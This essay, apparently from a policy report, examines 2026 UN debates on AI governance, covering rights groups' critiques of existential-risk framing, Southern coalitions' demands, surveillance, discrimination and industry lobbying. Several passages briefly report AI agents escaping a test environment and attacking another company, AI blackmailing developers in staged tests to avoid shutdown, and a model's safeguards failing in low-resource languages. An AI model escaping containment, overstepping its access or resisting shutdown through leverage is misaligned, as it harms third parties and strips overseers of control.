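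More than 100 organisations made a similar case in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted at length in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. They called the summit a closed-door event that focused too much on the remote "existential risks" of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They listed ordinary harms, such as losing a job because of an algorithm or being refused a fair loan because of one's postcode. British groups coordinated the letter, but the signatories included the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers in 167 countries and territories.

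Sunak answered that people did not need to worry about existential risk yet, but that governments had to prepare because the consequences would be so serious. He put £100 million into a taskforce to test models and said Britain would not rush to regulate. This can't have reassured the signatories, who wanted action against employers and police forces and a say for the people affected.

Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, used the harshest wording. Its *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, written in 2024 with the UN's Global Digital Compact in view, complains of "fear-mongering over science fiction risks that will never materialize". It also accuses groups close to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited money and time, of a "radically utilitarian" approach at odds with human rights.

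Access Now's "never" was too strong. Two years later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company. This was a small version of what Access Now had dismissed as fiction, though very far from extinction. Access Now's speaker at the Global Dialogue in July 2026 did not repeat the claim. He asked for binding rules on surveillance technology and for a halt to AI tools that help armies and governments break international law.

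### What the Southern networks asked for in 2026

The organisations above are mostly based in Europe and North America. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance are networks of developing-country groups, as Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, explains. They issued a joint statement just before the Dialogue opened, and CIPESA (2026), an African digital-policy organisation, published it in full. According to the two networks, AI has "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development", because the South supplies labour, minerals, land, energy and water to an industry that a handful of American and Chinese companies control. They made these main demands:

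- a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI that seriously endangers human rights, including spyware, social scoring, autonomous weapons guided by AI, and remote biometric recognition (identifying people at a distance from their faces or bodies);
- quick adoption of the proposed UN treaty on transnational corporations, which would hold them accountable for human rights violations and environmental damage in their supply chains, with provisions suited to AI;
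- a global facility for public computing power, a "CERN for AI" named after the physics laboratory that European states fund together, which researchers from developing countries could use;
- global commitments to pay for AI infrastructure and models that people in the South lead, on the principle from climate law that all states share a responsibility but the richer ones owe more;
- rules on data crossing borders that leave developing countries room to choose their own policies and give communities a say in how others use their data.

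The treaty may take a long time. The Human Rights Council set up a working group to negotiate it in 2014, and twelve years later campaigners were still asking states to adopt it. A moratorium would in theory be quicker, but each government would have to stop buying tools that its own police may want.

The two networks complained that international declarations had "consistently ignored and underplayed" harms to rights, democracy and the environment. They did not say what had received attention instead, and they did not mention existential risk. CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process* summarises an earlier submission in which the Alliance blamed a small number of countries and corporations from the Global North for dominating the debate. The Alliance also described "ethics dumping", in which developers test experimental systems in countries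 that lack the rules to stop them.

The networks did not rule out catastrophic risks either. On 31 July they joined three other coalitions in reviewing the Dialogue, and Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) records the result. The coalitions' list of AI uses for which a ban or moratorium would be appropriate starts with biometric mass surveillance and ends with systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The last item is a catastrophic risk, so these groups evidently think prohibitions can cover both kinds of danger.

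### The High Commissioner

Türk had been warning about corporate power for some time. In November 2025 he told a UN forum on business that when technology giants introduce tools such as generative AI, "human rights can be the first casualty", according to Scoop's *AI Misuse And Corporate Influence Present ‘Clear And Present’ Challenge* (2025). At the Dialogue in July 2026 he compared AI with medicines, which can spend 10 to 15 years in trials and review before going on sale. He also spoke there about present harms: mass surveillance, disinformation, bias, and harm to children and the environment.

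On 7 September, Türk (2026) went further in *HRC63*, his opening statement to the Human Rights Council. He shared the concern of industry insiders that "advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity", and gave the examples of AI that escapes its testing environment and AI that blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. The escapes were real, but the best-known cases of blackmail came from tests that researchers had staged. He asked for "cast-iron guarantees" on safety, independent verification, and red lines agreed by the countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains.

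Türk was relying on the judgement of people in the industry about how likely extinction is, and is not an authority on the question himself. But his speech shows that someone can easily hold both concerns. In the same passage he complained that a "handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI, then discussed AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment. He returned to the theme of power in November, when he said that AI was being run in a "medieval" way (Euronews, *AI being run in a 'medieval' way, says UN rights chief*, 2026).

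### Surveillance

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of stored photographs and alerts an officer when two look similar enough. Buenos Aires began using such a system in April 2019 to find people on Argentina's national list of fugitives. A few months later, police stopped Guillermo Ibarrola at a railway station and wrongly held him for six days over a robbery in a city some 600 kilometres away. The system had identified him correctly, but someone had put his identity number in the record of another man with almost the same name.

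Joseph Cannataci, then the UN special rapporteur on privacy, had visited Argentina that May and doubted that the system was proportionate. He said the list held 46,000 people, including children and people wanted for minor offences, and that nobody was carefully checking its accuracy. A court inquiry later found that the city had asked the national identity registry for biometric data on about seven million people. One judge suspended the system in April 2022, and another ruled that September that the city had introduced it unconstitutionally.

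The courts were effective in the end, but Argentina's national government has since expanded the use of AI in policing. Amnesty International's *Impact of Digital and AI-Assisted Surveillance on Assembly and Association Rights*, a submission to the UN special rapporteur on peaceful assembly, says the government has authorised AI, online patrols and predictive algorithms for police work. Amnesty is most worried about how these powers combine with a 2023 protocol against protests. The police could follow what people say online, identify them at a demonstration and keep the information in databases that outsiders cannot inspect.

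Amnesty also reports abuses linked to facial recognition in Hyderabad, India, and in New York, and unlawful digital surveillance of women and LGBTI activists in Thailand, including with the spyware Pegasus, which takes over a person's phone without needing AI. Much of what these organisations want to ban is surveillance technology in general, and AI makes part of it easier by sorting through recordings that no police force has enough officers to watch.

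Rights organisations often worry most about the chilling effect, in which people who think the state may be watching stop doing lawful things. Activists have told Amnesty's researchers that fear of surveillance made it harder to hold meetings, make telephone calls, organise protests and raise money. Some people in exile stopped contacting their families. This harm can occur even when nobody is watching, and it is hard to count because it consists of things people did not do.

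UN human rights experts also said in a joint statement that states often use surveillance tools against civil society, journalists, political opponents and minorities, according to Digital Watch's *UN experts warn of growing risks from digital surveillance and AI misuse*. They warned that AI without legal safeguards makes large-scale monitoring and predictive profiling possible, and raised the possibility of a binding international framework. Türk told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that digital surveillance was becoming a more powerful tool of repression in several countries, and named Angola, Myanmar and Serbia.

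### Discrimination

Nighat Dad founded Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation and sat on the UN advisory body whose interim report AlgorithmWatch criticised. At the Dialogue's human rights session, she said the foundation's helpline had documented more than 23,000 cases of technology-facilitated abuse over ten years, and that women, girls and young people suffered disproportionately (United Nations, *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, automatic transcript). The cases included fake sexual images of real women. Dad also blamed automated moderation that fails in Urdu, Hindi and Bengali, and recommendation systems that spread harassment further.

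The figure covers complaints to one helpline, so it can't show how common the abuse is in Pakistan. Dad also did not say how many of the cases involved AI. Few of the early ones probably did, because tools that let anyone make a convincing fake image are recent. The count is better evidence that AI is worsening an already large problem than that AI created it.

Dad's main charge of discrimination was against companies, which assess their products' effects on human rights where the law makes them, mainly in the European Union, and then sell the same products in poorer countries with no equivalent check. A woman in Lahore therefore gets less protection from the same system than a woman in Brussels. Dad called this a structural choice and not a "capacity gap". If she is right, training officials in Islamabad will not solve it, because company managers make the decision. She wanted uniform assessments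 in every market before deployment, and new ones whenever a system's capabilities change materially, including its ability to act on its own.

Dad also said that records like her foundation's are "unfunded, precarious, and treated as anecdote rather than evidence". Hugging Face had the engineers to reconstruct the 2026 attack on its systems action by action, but a helpline with uncertain funding can't reconstruct what happened to 23,000 people in the same detail.

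Other speakers gave broader figures. Sonia Livingstone, a member of the Scientific Panel, said that in research across 11 countries of the Global South, up to one child per classroom reported that someone had used AI to make sexually explicit fakes of them. In her view, in many everyday settings, including homes, schools and workplaces, the evidence that AI violates rights was currently "much more compelling" than the evidence that it benefits them. Sima Bahous, the head of UN Women, reported that almost one in four of the women activists, journalists and human rights defenders in the agency's survey had experienced online violence involving AI.

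Bahous also said that 44 per cent of assessed AI systems show gender bias. That figure appears to come from a 2021 analysis of 133 systems already known to be biased in some way. If so, it doesn't measure how common gender bias is among AI systems in general, and campaigners have enough sound evidence without it.

### Exclusion

Rights organisations use the word "exclusion" for two different problems. One is that a system wrongly denies a person something they are entitled to. The other is that people do not use AI, are not represented in its data and do not take part in meetings about it.

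Wrongful denial of subsidised food is well documented in the Indian state of Telangana. The state used a system called Samagra Vedika to look for families too well off to qualify. The system links government databases and estimates which records belong to the same person. Reporters writing for Al Jazeera found in 2024 that the state had cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 without notice. In one case the software wrongly matched a rickshaw puller with a car owner who had a similar name, and the rickshaw puller's family lost its rations.

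India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancellations in person. By the time officials reported back, they had processed about 206,000 requests for review and found roughly 15,500 of the applicants eligible, or 7.5 per cent. That is a large number to have wrongly refused food, but the rate can't be applied to all 1.86 million cards, because people who ask for a review differ from those who don't, and the algorithm did not cause every cancellation.

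Türk described this kind of failure in July 2026. When AI makes a decision without human agency, he said, "responsibility can disappear into the system". His examples were hiring, credit and the return of people to countries where they could face torture. He wanted a named person to have the authority, competence, time and independence to alter or stop the system. A judge of the Dominican Republic's Supreme Court said at the same session that no public institution can defend a decision by saying that the system told it what to do.

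The other kind of exclusion affects many more people. The five coalitions that reviewed the Dialogue note that 2.2 billion people are still offline and largely absent from the data companies use to train AI. The coalitions expect this gap to become harder to close. If developers train new models on the output of older ones, information missing from the older models is likely to be missing from the new ones too, even after these people get online. The coalitions therefore ask governments to treat data about under-documented groups, gathered with consent, as basic infrastructure. However, AI did not cause the lack of internet access, and governments would have reason to fix it even if AI did not exist.

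Linda Bonyo, the Kenyan lawyer who co-chaired the Dialogue's human rights session, said that an AI worker who should have been there had been unable to get a visa. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries, recommended expanding the agenda beyond technological risks to cover digital exclusion, inequality and the weak representation of developing countries. The recommendation was part of a joint statement endorsed by members of the coalition's advisory network.

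### Where the organisations part from the governments

The Southern networks and the G77 want much the same things on exclusion and on the concentration of computing power in a few companies. They differ most over human rights. Legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns compared delegations' statements from the July Dialogue in *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). They found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the G77's statement, and no reference to human rights in those of Türkiye, Japan and the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to AI grounded in international human rights law.

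The split does not fall neatly between North and South, since Japan is on one side and Uruguay on the other. Uruguay's delegation read out the G77 statement, but when speaking for itself at the human rights session, it called AI's effect on the protection of human rights "absolutely critical". Brazil, another member of the group, described its new rules to protect children online and its ban on making synthetic intimate images of real people. The joint text's silence probably reflects what more than 130 governments could agree on, and is weak evidence of any one government's views.

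The safety passage by the Group of 77 and China does raise rights concerns, since it mentions discrimination and international law, which includes human rights law. But "international law" gives campaigners less to hold a government to than an explicit reference to human rights law would, and G77 members had accepted stronger wording before. In March 2024 the General Assembly agreed by consensus that states should not use AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. Civil-society speakers kept citing that resolution in Geneva, and Access Now has asked the UN to spell out which systems it covers.

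The five coalitions came close to answering the G77's premise directly when they asked governments to treat AI governance as a human rights issue "rather than solely a developmental one". They also asked governments to account for their record in the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members examine one another's human rights performance. Access Now, a prominent critic of the existential-risk framing, had gone further in 2024. It called the wish to spread AI's benefits understandable, but said that the resulting focus on capacity-building, the G77's preferred subject, also drew attention away from AI's harms.

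The moratorium would expose the disagreement. The Southern networks want to stop the sale of remote biometric recognition and spyware worldwide. A ban on selling facial recognition to police forces is the kind of restriction that the G77 wants states to examine carefully, and some of the governments that would lose access regularly buy the technology.

Uganda, which chaired the G77 in 2024, had earlier bought a camera network with facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei for 126 million US dollars. Its police used the cameras to track down suspects after the opposition protests of November 2020. Researchers at the Institute of Development Studies in Britain and their African partners counted at least 2.7 billion dollars in known Nigerian contracts for surveillance technology between 2013 and 2022, though not all of it was AI. American, European, Israeli and Chinese companies have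 sold such equipment in Africa, so the sellers share the blame with the buyers.

Argentina is not a typical member of the G77, but it shows how a government's objections can differ from those of rights organisations. Milei told the General Assembly that regulating AI gives some people power over what others may create. Amnesty objects that his government is using AI to gain control over speech and public gatherings.

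Southern networks and governments both speak of sovereignty, but they can mean different things by it. For the networks, it mainly means protection from foreign companies and unequal trade rules, with communities having a say over their own data. A government can also use the word to stop the UN's human rights experts from asking how it uses surveillance cameras. The G77's own test for the Dialogue is whether more developing countries gain technology, and a new facial recognition system for the police would count as a success under that test.

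## Is existential risk a Northern idea?

Rights organisations complain about what the UN pays attention to. Some scholars ask an earlier question: who decided what counts as the worst thing AI could do? Put together from several authors, their argument has four premises:

1. The people who developed the idea of existential risk from AI mostly live and work in the Global North.
2. What they call the worst case reflects their own values and circumstances.
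3. AI already endangers the lives, livelihoods or cultures of some people in the Global South.
4. These dangers do not count as existential under the usual definition, because humanity as a whole would survive them.

The scholars conclude that the UN ranks Northern fears above Southern dangers when it adopts the existential-risk framing. Some critics go further and treat the fear of extinction as unfounded or as deserving little attention.

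### Who decides what the worst case is?

Gwagwa and Mollema, both researchers at Utrecht University, apply the argument to the UN in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024). They fear that without a broad consensus, the United States, China and the European Union will write the rules for AI and poorer countries will have to import them. They expect this to lead to two kinds of injustice.

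Cultural imposition means one society forcing its norms and customs on another, as colonial powers did. Gwagwa and Mollema see something similar when a country has to live with laws drafted in Brussels, or when its people come to depend on chatbots trained mainly on Western text. They object that people in the South get little choice about Western values, without claiming that those values are wrong.

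The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "hermeneutical injustice" for cases where people lack the shared concepts to describe their own experience because people like them had little part in forming those concepts. Her best-known example is sexual harassment, which had no accepted name until the 1970s, so women who suffered it struggled to explain to an employer what was wrong. With AI, a community might feel wronged by how a company uses data about the whole group, but find that the law recognises only the privacy of individuals.

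The term "AI safety" has a similar problem. At a webinar recorded in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Maia Levy Daniel, who spoke on Latin America, said that it has no perfect Spanish translation. The usual word, "seguridad", covers both safety and security. Latin American legislators are therefore debating an imported concept before they have agreed what it means in their own language.

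Gwagwa and Mollema argue that what people regard as the worst catastrophe is also "epistemically and culturally relative", because it depends on how they understand intelligence. Some might most fear a superintelligence that uses up everything else to make paper clips, while others might most fear a few companies controlling the world's information. Someone who thinks in terms of Ubuntu, an African tradition in which a person is a person through other people, would describe intelligence differently from an American AI developer.

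This argument is more convincing for the loss of humanity's prospects, which also counts as an existential risk, than for extinction. People disagree about what those prospects are. Someone who hopes that humanity will settle other planets might regard a comfortable future spent entirely on Earth as a terrible loss, but most people probably would not. By contrast, a machine that killed everyone would do so regardless of what they thought intelligence was, and the probability of this happening does not vary with culture.

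Gwagwa and Mollema write that existential risks "should not be downplayed entirely", and object only to treating them as the most important. They are nearly as critical of the opposing camp, because they think its usual focus on immediate harms is also rooted in Western concerns. They want states to agree first on which benefits and harms matter, with Southern views included, and then on common standards, with the UN as a regulator and not just a host. They say the two kinds of risk should be weighed only by probability and consequences, not by who fears them, which would also prevent the UN from dismissing a fear because Californians hold it.

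### Existential for whom?

*Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, by Singh and Vale, makes the more radical claim that AI is already an existential hazard for some populations. They wrote it for an alternative lexicon of AI terms that the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, was assembling. The essay's most recent examples date from 2021.

Their reasoning comes from the study of disasters. Whether an event destroys a society depends on the hazard and on how exposed and vulnerable people are. An earthquake that cracks walls in one city may flatten another where the buildings are weaker. Researchers who look only for hazards strong enough to wipe out everybody, such as asteroids or superintelligence, will therefore miss weaker ones that could wipe out a poor and badly protected population. Singh and Vale conclude that AI's military, economic and environmental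 risks to the South are already of "equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to the predicted ones.

Singh and Vale cite Libya as a military example of a pattern in which the North engineers weapons and tests them on the South. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that weapons with a "fire, forget and find" capability had been used there against retreating fighters and supply convoys. These weapons can seek out a target without a data link to their operator.

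Libya is a poor fit for the pattern. The panel named the Kargu-2, a drone from a Turkish company that was used on the side of Libya's UN-recognised government. It did not establish that the drone had killed anyone without human direction. Much of the essay's other evidence on casualties concerns remotely piloted drones. The example does support the fear that poorer countries meet new weapons early, which Sierra Leone's foreign minister raised at the Security Council in 2025. But it doesn't show a threat to the survival of Libyans as a people.

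The economic example has not held up so far. Singh and Vale expected chatbots to take work from call centres in countries such as the Philippines, threatening the survival of people with no other income. Instead, the Philippine outsourcing industry grew from about 1.3 million workers in 2020 to about 1.8 million in 2024. Today's AI agents may yet prove them right, but a country can recover from even the painful loss of an industry, whereas extinction is permanent, so "equivalent magnitude" is an overstatement.

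A stronger case for asking "existential for whom?" comes from the Pacific. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori master's student who spoke for Oceania at the Brookings webinar, described "techno saviors conjuring fears of digital gods while real waters rise". He pointed to Tuvalu, which is trying to preserve its culture in case it loses its territory, and asked, "Safety for whom? Safety from what? Safety where?" A nation can disappear while humanity survives, and its loss would be as permanent as any covered by the definition of existential risk.

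AI is at most a small cause of the rising sea, so the comparison is about whose disaster gets attention. Kereopa-Yorke tried to connect the two by saying that data centres drain up to 6 per cent of district water supplies. That figure matches one reported from West Des Moines, Iowa, where Microsoft has a cluster of data centres, so it may not describe the Pacific. He also said the AI safety movement had failed, but not because its goals were unimportant. Brookings had invited other Southern panellists who took risks from frontier AI seriously.

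People involved in climate politics have made the same complaint. *The End of the World, for Whom?* describes a family and colleagues who came out of "shattered post-apocalyptic worlds". On this view, colonised peoples have already lived through the end of a world, and they notice that the danger of such an ending became a global priority only when it threatened everyone else.

### The critique of longtermism

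Longtermism offers a reason to rank the risks of AI above rising seas. Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, sets out its three premises: future people matter morally, there could be enormous numbers of them, and we have a duty to benefit them. Leading longtermists think climate change is unlikely to cause extinction. If preventing extinction matters far more than anything else, then preventing Tuvalu's disappearance is a low priority, even though its loss would be sad.

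In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attacked longtermism as one of seven related ideologies, which they call the TESCREAL bundle after the ideologies' initials. The others are transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism and effective altruism. Adherents of several look forward to enhanced humans, or to a civilisation spread across space. Gebru and Torres argue that the bundle drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traces the values behind much of this effort to the "Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century", and says that racism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement.

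Critics of longtermism often quote a passage from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, and Kessler does too. Beckstead reasoned that rich countries innovate more and have more productive workers, so saving a life there probably has larger effects on the future. He therefore found it plausible that saving a life in a rich country was "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He also wrote that the two would be about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards, and he set aside questions of justice. He did not propose moving aid to rich countries. These caveats make the passage less alarming, but the argument still makes the importance of saving people depend partly on their country's productivity, and a delegate from Malawi has good reason to object to that.

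Some other readings are less fair. In 2008 the American economist Robin Hanson suggested that refuges against extinction might include hunter-gatherers, since they would know how to survive. Two scholars later took him to be proposing slavery. Hanson replied in *Bizarre Accusations* that he obviously meant hiring them. Even if he meant hiring, he valued hunter-gatherers for their usefulness in rebuilding after a catastrophe and said little about what they might want for themselves.

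Defenders of longtermism answer that it does not depend on the stranger ideas grouped with it under the label "TESCREAL". *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* points out that if humanity never left Earth and lasted only as long as an average mammal species, there would still be trillions of future people. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. It covers both people who want AGI as soon as possible and people who want to stop anyone from building it, so it is a poor guide to what any of them would do at the UN.

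Gebru and Torres also agree with some of their opponents more than the dispute suggests. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, reports their argument that nobody can safely build a system whose uses are undefined. Yoshua Bengio reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument.

The larger problem for this critique, as for AlgorithmWatch's, is that people can fear extinction without accepting longtermism. More than four-fifths of the people alive today live in developing countries, counting China. If AI had a one in a hundred chance of killing everyone, a figure chosen only for illustration, the expected toll would be about 80 million people now living, more than 65 million of them in developing countries. Someone who gave no weight to future generations could still think that worth preventing.

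### Did the idea come from the North?

The idea that AI poses an existential risk came mostly from the North. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine might design ever better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Nick Bostrom developed the modern theory of existential risk at Oxford, and the one-sentence extinction warning of 2023 came from San Francisco. Much of the funding for this work came from technology fortunes. African governments have taken up little of this thinking. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examines 35 of their speeches and statements from 2023 to 2026 and finds that their safety concerns were overwhelmingly near-term.

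But existential risk is not only a Northern idea. Yi Zeng, who brought extinction into the Security Council's formal debate, works in Beijing, and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) includes existential risks in its definition of AI safety. Fear of the end of the world is much older than AI, and *Apocalypse from Below* considers that fear's place in the politics of oppressed people.

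Research on the subjects that critics of existential-risk framing prefer also comes mostly from the North. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Nepal, examined 692 publications on bias in AI. The first author was in the United States for 48.7 per cent of them, and for 58.3 per cent of those on general methods for measuring and reducing bias, which other researchers then apply to medicine or language models. Twenty of the 692 had a first author in India. If a Northern origin were grounds for rejecting an idea, most research on algorithmic discrimination would have to be rejected too.

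### Does its content ignore the South?

Whether existential risk is a Northern idea depends partly on who writes the research, who pays for it, and where its examples come from. In the best recent count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, 8 mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Only 11 per cent mentioned any harm to people or social groups.

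These numbers are weak evidence about existential risk. Silva counted only what appeared in titles and abstracts, and deliberately defined safety narrowly, so that most work on social bias fell under ethics. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers dealt with the inner workings of models, attacks on them, or training them to behave as intended. A paper about the inner workings of a model would not normally name any community. Only 28 safety papers dealt with keeping AI under control, deception by AI, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Race is also an imperfect stand-in for the Global South. When Silva counted papers mainly about the South, the ethics literature also had few, 42 out of 4,226.

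*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) counts eleven members in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Only two, Kenya and Singapore, belong to the Global South, and Singapore is richer per person than most of Europe. The institutes study frontier models, while software that allocates welfare or health care in poorer countries goes largely unexamined.

Such neglect can make safety work worse even by its own standards. Jam Kraprayoon, who spoke on Southeast Asia at the Brookings webinar, wanted developers to adapt their safeguards to languages with little training data. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack in English but agrees in Khmer, English speakers are at risk too.

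In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) object that debates about AGI often treat its social effects as the same for every population. In their worst case, AGI makes already marginalised people "functionally irrelevant" to the systems that run the world. This could permanently ruin the prospects of billions without killing anyone. A warning only about extinction would leave out this scenario, although the full definition of existential risk arguably covers it.

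So the charge of neglect has some support, especially when applied to institutions. A better test would record which countries, languages and kinds of victim appear in the best-known catastrophe scenarios and safety evaluations.

### Does a Northern origin make it false?

An idea that began in the North is not necessarily wrong for the South, as climate change shows. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much warming carbon dioxide would cause. He later wrote that people could look forward to better climates, especially in colder regions. His basic physics was right, and Tuvalu relies on modern versions of it when it asks the world to cut emissions. But his optimism about the consequences was more reasonable for Sweden than for a low-lying atoll.

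Where an idea comes from can still affect how much to trust it. Most delegates cannot check a technical argument about superintelligence, so they have to rely on experts. If those experts share a background, a circle of friends and a set of funders, a hundred of their signatures are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions. Wealthy people may also notice extinction sooner than other dangers, because it is one of the few their money would not protect them from. This could explain why the subject gets so much attention, but it does not show that the danger is unreal.

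Evidence that outsiders can examine reduces the need for trust. An engineer in Nairobi can study how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without accepting anything Bostrom wrote about the far future. But how much to spend on a possible extinction, and how much on a flood that is already coming, depends on what people value as well as on probabilities. AI researchers have no special authority over what people should value.

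## Does the framing serve AI companies?

Executives and investors in AI have helped spread the extinction warning, so critics suspect that it benefits them. These critics fear regulatory capture, in which rules are bent to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), citing Thomas Metcalf, names three conditions that make an industry prone to capture, and AI meets all of them: rapid innovation, knowledge that regulators lack, and concentrated resources.

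Critics allege four ways in which companies gain:

- warnings advertise the power of their products;
- licensing and testing rules shut out smaller rivals;
- talk of future dangers postpones liability for present ones;
- company leaders get a seat where governments make the rules.

The evidence is strongest that the framing gets companies seats in policy discussions, though companies that play down the danger get seats too. A reputation for safety helps a company recruit, and some proposals would hold back foreign competitors. Companies have also tried to escape liability for present harms, but mostly with arguments that don't involve existential risk.

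### Lobbying and election money

If AI companies wanted to use fear of catastrophe to get themselves regulated, one would expect them to support laws meant to prevent catastrophe. In the United States they have mostly opposed such laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans from developers of models that cost more than 100 million US dollars to train. The Center for AI Safety had published the one-sentence extinction statement, and its political arm co-sponsored the bill. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed that statement, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After it was amended, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

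The companies that warn most about existential risk spent far less on lobbying in 2024 than Meta, whose chief AI scientist disputed the danger before the Security Council that year. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying of all kinds, while OpenAI spent less than $2 million and Anthropic less than $1 million.

Election spending in 2026 was far larger. Super PACs are American political funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, wants lighter regulation. By February it had announced more than $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the June total lower, at more than $75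 million, perhaps because the February figure included pledges.

One of the network's main targets was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who, as NOTUS reports, had written one of the first state laws on AI safety. Bores lost after Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent 21.3 million dollars for or against him, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That was more than two-fifths of what the two networks spent in all the primaries.

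Public First favours stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to a non-profit affiliated with Public First, which does not have to name its donors and had disclosed no others by February. AI companies and their investors were therefore on both sides, and the side against regulation had more known money. That side gained little from its spending in November. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed lost.

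This spending does not fit easily with the simple claim that the industry promotes fear in order to be regulated. A more careful critic could still argue that companies ask for rules from bodies that cannot impose them, while their executives and investors fight rules that governments could enforce. Asking the Security Council carries very little risk, since the United States has a veto. OpenAI's record fits this description fairly well, although Brockman's donations were personal. Anthropic's fits it less well, because the company has paid to support regulation in the United States.

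### Who pays for work on existential risk?

AlgorithmWatch told the UN that technology firms and investors had put "enormous financial resources" behind longtermist ideas. It gave no figures and supported the claim only with a news report about billionaire-funded lobbying.

The general claim is right. For years the largest funder of research on AI risk was Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in 2023, had received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum. Some donors also have a stake in the companies. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who funds much work on extinction risk, led Anthropic's first large investment round, and Moskovitz took part.

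These ties are a good reason to ask for disclosure. But the recipients have often campaigned for things the companies did not want, including the pause and SB 1047, which makes it less likely that the donors were trying to protect their investments. The money more likely influences which questions researchers study, since scientists who want grants tend to pick subjects that get funded.

### Warnings as advertising

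A company that warned about AI's dangers as a form of advertising would keep its warnings general and say little about its own failures. It would also stop issuing warnings once they cost more than they earned.

There is some evidence of the first two. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because of possible misuse, and the decision attracted worldwide press coverage. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2026 Australia's government did not learn of the June breach of its health statistics until months later, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was freely giving general warnings.

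In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) of Anthropic writes that many recruits joined the company because of some responsible practice there. He asks them to explain this to the firms they turned down, so that those firms will copy the practice, and says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He presents this as a way to make the whole industry safer, which it may be. A reputation for responsibility also gives Anthropic a commercial advantage, which would shrink if people stopped believing that AI was dangerous. This does not show, however, that talk of extinction helps sell subscriptions.

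The warnings of September 2026 drew hostility from the US president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Donald Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". He also asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, adds that Trump boasted of his administration's criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and singled out Amodei. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but that dispute began over limits on military use and surveillance, so it can't be counted as a consequence of the extinction warning.

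On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted better alignment and protection against model theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. By his account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks would be almost half of a three-month gap.

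Outside forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected less from the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the group's estimate that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues. The group expected more from a different commitment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on its successors. It estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if kept up throughout the period of fastest progress.

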